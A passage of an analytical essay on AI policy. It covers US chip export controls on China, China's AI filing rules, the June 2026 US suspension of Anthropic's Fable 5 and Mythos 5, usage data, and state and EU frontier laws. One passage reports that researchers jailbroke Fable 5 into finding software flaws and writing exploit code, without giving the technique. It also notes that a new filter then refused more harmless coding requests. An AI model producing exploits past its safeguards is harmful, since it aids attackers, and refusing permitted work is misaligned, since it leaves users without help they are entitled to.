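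In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test as part of a package that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes as closing loopholes. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) says that a chip now needed a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also needed one if it packed that performance into a small enough area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of only about 2,370 but faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model.

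| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the H100, its predecessor the A100, and advanced chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Licences for the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences for advanced chips worldwide | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Tighter |
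| July–August 2025 | H20 sales may resume, with 15% of revenue going to the government | Looser |
| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, and for exports to five more countries | Tighter |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone furthest. Besides chips, it covered the weights, or trained parameters, of some closed models, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the rule's licences and country quotas would hit mainstream products and risked "undermining U.S. leadership" (SIA, 2025). Opponents of licensing AI make the same argument. Nobody can check the association's prediction, because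 the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The administration changed its mind about the H20 twice that year. In April it began requiring licences to export the chip, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell. By the time sales could resume, Beijing was telling Chinese companies not to buy the chip. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had gone from 95% to zero.

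In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and better memory. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 threshold. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. China may receive at most half as many units of any chip as American customers have received.

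BIS estimates that the basic application form takes about half an hour to complete, but as with AI licences, the wait matters more. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The Commerce Department both promotes and restricts American exports, a combination of duties that Congress ended for nuclear power in 1974. But the licences led to few sales. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had approval but deliveries were still negligible, with both governments scrutinising them.

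The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. In force since 19 November, it requires a licence to supply a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China. It exempts the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which smugglers might send chips on to China, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller reports the sale as required.

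Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800s. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a foreign data centre would now need a licence to rent DeepSeek the same cluster.

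Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence or stop. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). American reactor builders had the same problem in the 1970s, when regulators changed the requirements after companies had committed their money. Nvidia has also had this problem, because it designed the H800 and then the H20 to meet a limit that officials later changed.

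### Whether the controls hold China back

Chinese developers have said that export controls on chips hold them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Companies that are behind have a reason to blame a shortage of chips, but DeepSeek gave a specific example in its technical report on V3.2. It acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because the company had trained it with less compute.

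Black-market prices suggest that export controls are limiting China's supply of advanced chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips in China had surged to $2.8 million. If smuggling could meet demand, competition among smugglers would keep the price close to the American one.

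China's own production is growing but still small. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon plans to make 500,000 chips, Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April. Huawei's published specifications give the 950PR a total processing performance of about 8,000, half that of an H200, so Huawei's planned output equals about 380,000 H200s by that measure. The largest American data centres each hold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them newer than the H200. Chan says China's main bottleneck is a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity. Chinese factories can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the older machines they use instead produce more defective chips.

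One piece of evidence against the controls is DeepSeek's R1, which rivalled American models in January 2025, more than two years after the first controls. In an essay shared on LessWrong as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that DeepSeek's savings were roughly what the industry expected from steadily improving methods, and that developers spend such savings on better models instead of buying fewer chips. If useful compute is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, a published method raises efficiency in both countries and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. DeepSeek also trained V3, R1's base model, on H800 chips that were legal to export until October 2023, so R1 is better evidence that the first threshold was badly drawn than that chips don't matter.

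Smuggling is a bigger gap in the controls. According to the Washington Examiner, the Justice Department announced a $2.5 billion case in March 2026 that would be the largest export-control violation in American history. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Alexander, who cites these figures on Astral Codex Ten, says BIS has only about $50 million a year for policing chips. On these estimates, smuggling roughly triples the compute China adds, but the controls still leave China far behind.

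Distillation is another way around the controls because it requires access to an American model but comparatively few chips. A White House memorandum accused Chinese groups of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract American models' capabilities. Chan thinks distillation is serious but has limits, and he credits Chinese laboratories with inventions of their own, such as DeepSeek's more efficient way of handling long texts.

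The most important objection is that the controls may lose America its lead later. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41%. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking, for which Beijing promised "extraordinary measures" in its latest five-year plan. Alexander replies that Beijing would seek independence whatever Washington sold it. Beijing's behaviour in 2025 supports his view, because it discouraged purchases of the H20 just when Washington was willing to allow them.

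Some restricted chips still reach China, and the controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers they might not have won otherwise. But on this evidence, Chinese developers would almost certainly be closer to the frontier without the controls, though nobody has a good estimate of how many months closer.

### Amodei and Huang

Amodei and Huang both say they want America to lead, but they disagree about whether selling chips to China would help. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei called the H200 decision "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported. A month earlier, Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

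Huang called the controls a failure in 2025. He argued that a large share of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that if they can't buy Nvidia's chips they will build their software around Huawei's, which other countries may then adopt. He was more cautious before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but also that America should get the best chips first and more of them than anyone else. He did not ask for permission to sell more to China.

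The senators asked mostly about smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded to the chairman, Tim Scott, that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and said he had not believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the inquiry, was diverting chips. Scott said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wanted strict chip controls and strict limits on AI development at home.

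Both executives have money at stake, since Nvidia wants the Chinese market back and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need Nvidia's chips. Who is right depends on whether a chip sold to China replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the total. While Chinese factories are short of capacity, they can sell nearly every chip they make, so an imported H200 mostly adds to the total, which favours Amodei for now. Huang's argument will be stronger if Chinese chips stop being scarce, because American chips would then take sales from Huawei. But it also assumes that customers find it hard to leave Nvidia's software, and Chan notes that Huawei has been making its chips more compatible with that software to help them switch.

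### Opposing safety rules while selling chips

Alexander argues that some opponents of safety rules are inconsistent because they warn about losing to China but support selling it chips. His main example is Sacks, who questioned the consensus in Washington that selling AI chips abroad would harm the United States. The Institute for Progress estimated that large sales of a chip then under discussion could cut the American advantage in newly added compute to about 1.7 times.

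Alexander equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that basis, a drop in the advantage from 10 to 1.7 times would erase about 77% of the lead (1 − log(1.7) / log(10)), or nine to eighteen months. He estimated that disclosure and testing rules would shorten the lead by a few days. Even a licence that stopped training for three months per generation would take three to six generations to shorten it as much as the drop in compute advantage.

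These numbers are a worst case for chip sales. They cover the chips each country adds in one year, not its total stock, and the chip in question belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which Washington has not approved for China. H200 deliveries have been tiny. The measured American lead is also shorter than one to two years, so the conversion to months probably overstates the loss. But the comparison would still hold even if the estimate were far off, at least against the mild rules Alexander had in mind.

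If leadership is defined by whose technology the world uses, one can defend both chip sales and light regulation, because selling chips spreads American technology and delaying an American model loses customers. Sacks has used that definition, but his warning about a lead measured in months is about capability, and chip sales are harmful by that measure too. It is inconsistent to judge chip sales by the customers they win but safety rules by how much they shorten the lead.

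Another argument for selling chips to China is that scarcity has made Chinese engineers more efficient. Alexander points out that people who believe this should expect costly safety rules to make American engineers more efficient too, but he has not found any who do.

The opposite combination, strict chip controls and strict rules at home, is easier to defend. Amodei told ChinaTalk that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed". If two countries are evenly matched, neither will risk slowing down, but a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety. The controls create the time needed to follow his pacing rules. This works only if the controls hold, and it is too early to know whether the November rule has closed the rental route.

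Supporters of chip controls who say that officials are too slow and ignorant to license AI models need to explain why they trust officials to judge chip designs, foreign customers and data centres around the world. BIS's record of reversals suggests that their doubts are reasonable but apply to chips too.

### American satellites after 1999

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed seconds after launch. Engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped China investigate this and earlier failures, and members of Congress concluded that the engineers' advice could improve Chinese missiles. Congress then moved commercial satellites onto the State Department's list of arms. From March 1999 an American company needed an arms-export licence to sell a satellite, even to a European ally, and often to discuss its technical details with a foreign customer.

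The American share of the market then fell. The Aerospace Industries Association has cited a drop from 73% in 1995 to about 25% in 2005. Measured by manufacturing revenue, the share fell less, from a little over 60% in the late 1990s to around 40%. Operators worldwide ordered only about 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year, so losing four orders could lower the share by 20 points.

There were other causes too. The telecommunications boom collapsed soon after the rules changed, and European manufacturers had been merging and improving since before 1999. In a government survey published in 2007, American space companies attributed about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 to the arms rules. That is nearly $590 million a year, compared with the roughly $49 million a year they reported spending on compliance. Companies may exaggerate the cost of rules they dislike,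 but these rules clearly lost them some customers. The French manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites free of controlled American parts, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets. American investigators later found controlled parts in some of those satellites.

Satellites support the fear that licensing cedes a market better than reactors do, because foreign buyers could buy elsewhere. But most of the business went to Europe rather than China, and the rules covered exports, so they are weak evidence about licences to build or use something at home. The loss was also temporary. Congress allowed most commercial satellites to come off the arms list, a change that took effect in 2014, but kept the ban on sending them to China. SpaceX has since made the United States by far the largest launcher and operator of satellites.

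The November 2026 chip rule repeats one feature of the satellite rules that drove customers away. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule has no minimum level of American content, so it covers any foreign-made system that contains a controlled American chip. A satellite builder could avoid such a rule by leaving out American parts. A data-centre owner in Malaysia can't yet do that without accepting much worse chips, but Huawei would gain if that changed.

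### How China got the AP1000

An American company that wants to sell a reactor abroad needs a cooperation agreement between the United States and the buyer's government, an export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the equipment, and permission from the Department of Energy to share the technology. The United States signed its agreement with China in 1985 but did not put it into effect until 1998, partly because of concern about Chinese nuclear exports to other countries.

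Export controls did not keep Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor out of China. In 2007 Westinghouse won a contract to build four of them at Sanmen and Haiyang, and agreed to transfer the design. The American government supported the sale. By late 2010 Westinghouse had handed over more than 75,000 documents, the *Financial Times* reported. Chinese engineers produced their own version, the CAP1000, and a larger reactor, the CAP1400. China holds the rights to the CAP1400, which began supplying power in 2024. American prosecutors later charged a Chinese military officer with stealing, during the same period as the transfer, Westinghouse pipe designs that the deal did not cover.

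Westinghouse accepted these terms because American orders had dried up decades earlier and Areva, its French rival, was competing for the same contract. Opponents of licensing can fairly say that a healthier home market would have given Westinghouse more bargaining power. But the US government approved the transfer under a licensing system that allowed it to refuse. It tightened the rules on nuclear technology for China only in 2018, long after Westinghouse had handed over the documents. The transfer explains only part of China's success, because the Hualong One, China's most widely built new design, was developed mainly from French technology.

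Chinese companies bought Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor and learned to build their own, which gives reason to doubt Huang's hope that selling to China will keep it dependent. But Westinghouse sold the design along with the reactors, while Nvidia sells H200 chips without the information needed to make them. Selling China the machines that print advanced chips would be closer to what Westinghouse did, and Washington has worked since the first Trump administration to keep the best of those machines out of the country.

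## Approval rules for AI already in force

China requires companies to get official approval before releasing a chatbot to the public. In June 2026, the American government forced one of the world's best AI models off the market for 19 days. Both cases are relevant to the third premise, that approval rules would slow AI, and the fourth, that Chinese developers would continue at the same pace while American ones waited.

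### What China regulates

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has added AI rules in stages. Since March 2022, companies have had to file details of any recommendation algorithm with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which covers most services able to influence a large audience. They had ten working days after launch to file, so the rule did not delay launches. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a safety assessment and a filing before a chatbot opens to the public.

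Beijing evidently worried about slowing its own industry. The April 2023 draft of the measures covered research as well as public services, and would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version requires companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempts those that develop models without offering them to the public in China.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file's data. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that regulators were pursuing missing labels by the end of that year. An amended Cybersecurity Law followed in January 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes its AI clause as a general promise of closer monitoring and oversight, which may lead to more rules. The most specific new measures concern AI companions. According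 to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, companions above certain thresholds, such as a million registered users, must now pass a security assessment, and app stores must check compliance before listing them. The founder of one companion app, Alien Chat, faces prosecution over pornography that its model generated.

Nearly all of these rules concern what Chinese users might read, see or do. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* says the registry leaves out companies' internal use of AI, non-public research such as military work, and operations overseas. The rules require approval to offer a chatbot to the public, much as a reactor needs an operating licence, but they have no equivalent of a construction permit, since developers don't need permission to train a model.

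### One filing, step by step

According to AppInChina's commercial guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company that wants to launch a chatbot app in China must complete a full filing if it trained, adapted or runs its own model. If the app only calls another company's filed model, the company just needs to register the app with a local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

The company in Beijing then tests itself. A standard from 2024, which CSET translated, names more than 30 risks. Some, such as biased answers and leaks of personal data, worry regulators everywhere. Others concern what a model may tell people about Chinese politics and history. These are the main pass marks:

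| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

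The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to answer anything remotely political. A national standard based on this one took effect in November 2025.

These tests suit censorship better than catastrophic risk. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which would be far too many if one bad answer could help someone build a weapon. A regulator worried about rare disasters would need very different tests. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, for example, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

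Next, the company sends the provincial office of the CAC its assessment, blocked keywords and test questions, along with accounts that let officials try the model. The officials may ask for changes before they pass the file to the national regulator. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, says that companies with gaps in their filings should expect more rounds of feedback, and that no refusals have been publicly disclosed. Some companies may still fail to get approval, because those that give up during the review would not be counted as refused.

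Many companies also have to file their algorithm under the 2022 rules, an arrangement Chambers calls "dual filing". AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* says the algorithm filing takes up to 40 working days. ChinaTalk says the generative AI filing usually takes two to five months. The CAC then publishes the service's name, and the company must display its filing number to users, according to Digital Policy Alert.

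Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* presents two views. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now only register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan says regulators turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's description better fits the steps for a company with its own model, which cannot lawfully open its service until officials are satisfied, while Zhang's fits the lighter procedure for apps built on a model that has already been filed.

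### Whether filing slowed Chinese companies

Baidu, the Chinese search company, is the clearest case of delay. It unveiled Ernie Bot, its competitor to ChatGPT, on 16 March 2023, but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval. Only invited testers could use it during those five and a half months. The CAC was still writing the measures for most of that time, so Baidu was waiting for the rules as well as for a decision under them.

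Many services have since cleared the system. By the end of 2025, 748 had completed the full filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). AppInChina's guide gives 988 by 30 June 2026, along with 598 registered apps. These totals imply about 37 filings a month in 2025 and 40 a month in the first half of 2026. It is unknown how many services there would have been without the requirement.

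The typical wait for approval is about three months, as long as some estimates of China's lag behind America. But the wait seems to apply mainly to a company's first service. ChinaTalk notes that new versions of a model generally don't appear in the registry, which suggests that companies don't usually repeat the full procedure for each update. Developers can also keep training, and sell abroad, while they wait. The delay therefore doesn't accumulate with each generation of models.

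Chinese developers complain more about US restrictions than about the CAC. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a conference in Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin names export controls and American blacklists as their main grievance. Developers may be careful about criticising their own government to a foreign visitor. Still, the chip shortage reduces their computing power and takes up engineers' time with every model, whereas filing with the CAC does not.

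The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida that opposes licensing, warns that Washington could follow Beijing, which it says turned registration into licensing and now has a veto over what AI products can output. This is a serious objection to giving officials that power, but it isn't evidence that approval rules make a country fall behind. China's record suggests they don't, since its companies need approval for every new public AI service and have stayed within months of the frontier.

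That record partly supports the fourth premise. China's rules slow public launches but do not restrict research, so they give no reason to expect Chinese developers to stop improving their models if American developers had to wait for approval.

### Washington's interventions of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. On 2 June Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and left it to the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

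Developers of those models could then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Companies often let partners use a powerful model before the public, so the public might wait longer than 30 days. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the order gives officials no deadlines for responding and leaves developers little room to contest a designation.

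Ten days later the Commerce Department took a more drastic step. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

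On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

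Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models could find the flaws, and all of them could produce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China. If Anthropic is right, foreign hackers could download from a Chinese company anything the order kept from them. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the jailbreak, but other researchers can check the result.

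To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more coding requests that were harmless, which an older model then answered. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and a significant amount of compute.

Unlike a ban on public release, the order could also have affected research. According to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, the rules barred Anthropic from offering the models even to its own foreign employees. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a long ban on those terms might have slowed work on the next model, and delays of that kind accumulate.

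Next, on 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company did this at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI said it did not want limited access to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company cooperated because it thought this was the best route to a wider release within weeks. The government lifted the restrictions by 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

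### A licence with no published rules

The text of the June order does not require companies to get permission before releasing frontier AI models, but it is less clear whether America now licenses them in practice. A White House official told reporters that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026) and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model. But OpenAI accepted the government's request two weeks after seeing a competitor lose its best product, and no company has yet tested what would happen if it refused.

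In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the system is in effect a licence. He argues that the order to Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The government now influences the standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when everyone else can. He thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. But he objects to the secrecy, and to a president with a record of punishing his enemies.

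The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for Lawfare, lists basic questions this left open, such as which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

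Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the result "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described it as the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. It also suggested that officials wanted to hurt Anthropic more than they feared Fable 5. That is speculation, although Anthropic had quarrelled with the administration over military use of its models, and the Defense Department had already tried to label the company a supply-chain risk.

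The legal basis was also doubtful. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not made the order public. An essay for the Harvard Law Review blog argued that export-control law did not fit the order well, partly because the administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have covered model weights.

The events of June 2026 give opponents of licensing better evidence than anything in the history of reactors. They can point out that the American government intervened in an AI release with no published test, changed course within three weeks and extracted promises in the process. A reactor builder in the 1970s at least knew which rules the regulator was changing. Unlike America's, China's pass marks are public, whatever one thinks of their purpose.

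Supporters of licensing can reasonably answer that a proper statute would fix most of these faults. Conner wants Congress to write clear procedures and let companies go to court, and Anthropic asked for strong rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. But no such system exists. The one in force is improvised, and Axios' *AI+ Government* calls it a "shadow AI policy".

The direct delays were still short. On 12 June, Anthropic warned that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to the whole industry, LBC reported. Officials did not do so, and American companies kept releasing frontier models through the summer and autumn.

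### What Chinese developers gained

In late June, the risk consultancy RANE warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, seemed well placed to benefit. It launched GLM-5.2 one day after Anthropic shut off Fable 5, according to Shen's *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (2026). Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the shutdown could not have improved it, though it did bring the model good publicity.

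*Claude Fable5被禁引市场分化* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that Z.ai's shares rose 91% in the days after the shutdown, while those of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, rose 25%. But shareholders were reacting to a strong new model as well as the shutdown, and it is unclear from the share prices how much each contributed.

Usage is a better measure. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models, and it publishes how many tokens each one handles. A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), collected the weekly shares of eight leading companies. Grouping them by country gives a different picture from the post's own headline, which was that Z.ai had eaten Anthropic's pie:

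| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Z.ai gained, but the five Chinese companies together lost almost two points after the shutdown. Most of Z.ai's new traffic probably came from other Chinese developers. Its gain was also smaller than it looks in the table, because an older Z.ai model was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, roughly 2% of the total, according to the post's daily figures.

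Anthropic's share fell 3.1 points from its peak in the week it launched Fable 5, but only 1.5 points from the week before the launch. Its traffic in the last week of June, 5.63 trillion tokens, was over a fifth higher than in that earlier week because the whole market was growing. These data don't show a Chinese victory. They are also rough, since the post doesn't explain why companies outside the table went from almost nothing to nearly 5%.

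Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter. Gordon reports that they held the top four places in the week before he wrote, and that DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. According to Forkast, Chinese models had accounted for at least 30% of American businesses' token usage on the platform every week since early February. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that the share was about 60% by July, up from less than 10% a year earlier.

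The June interventions may have caused some of that large rise between February and July, since they happened during it, but other causes look stronger. DigitalToday says that several American companies had switched from flat subscriptions to charging by the token, which made the cost more noticeable to corporate customers. Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3 in July, although companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before then, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

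OpenRouter also attracts customers who like to shop around. In business spending as a whole, however, Anthropic gained more share than any other AI supplier in July, the month Fable 5 returned, according to data from the business payments company Ramp (Fortune, 2026). Its share rose 1.1 points to 43.5%. Ramp's economist found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on Anthropic or OpenAI.

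This does not settle what a permanent licence would do. Nineteen days is too short for a large company to choose a new supplier, test it and move its work. Customers could also expect Fable 5 to come back, and they had good substitutes from Anthropic itself and from OpenAI, which they would not have if a licence delayed every American model.

In a similar episode in Italy, users adjusted quickly to a short ban. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT there in spring 2023 after an order from the Italian privacy regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. People turned to tools that disguised their location. A week of usage data isn't enough to distinguish that sort of workaround from a lasting change of supplier.

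Damage to trust would come more slowly. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Gordon that no government had ever ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality, and that companies and governments abroad would now look at alternatives. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) describes rival products that Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing were quick to offer. If foreign customers do leave, American developers will lose the business over years, as American satellite makers did, and not all of it will go to China.

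The episode had no measurable effect on the lead in capability. Fable 5's lead over Chinese models could have shrunk only by as much as those models improved while it was away, and no Chinese company could have trained a rival from scratch in those 19 days.

### American states and the European Union

Elsewhere, the laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure and let developers release models without waiting for anyone.

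| Law | When it applies | Main duties of the largest developers | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | No approval needed |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No approval needed |
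| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | No approval needed |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission can order a withdrawal |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, the trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026. A company with Anthropic's revenue takes in that maximum in less than ten minutes. Illinois goes furthest of the three. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors may find that a company has broken its own safety promises, but the audits do not delay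 the release of any particular model.

Under its AI Act, the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, about half the estimate for GPT-4. The developer has to notify the Commission but doesn't have to wait for an answer. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act is stricter about AI systems for certain uses, such as choosing whom to hire. Their makers must complete an assessment before selling them, though they can usually do it themselves. The EU has moved to postpone most of those duties until December 2027.

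The best-known figures for the cost of these laws are forecasts. In 2021 the Commission expected compliance to add €6,000–7,000, or about 4%, to the cost of a €170,000 high-risk system, excluding the company-wide quality controls the Act also requires. For frontier models, the most useful estimate is still Alexander's figure of about 1% of training cost, which he made before any of the state laws had taken effect.

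Europe offers some evidence on delay, but it comes from older laws. In June 2024, Meta put off launching its AI assistant there after privacy regulators objected, and it released a limited version nine months later. While European users waited, Meta's researchers in California kept working and its sales continued everywhere else.

### The model OpenAI held back

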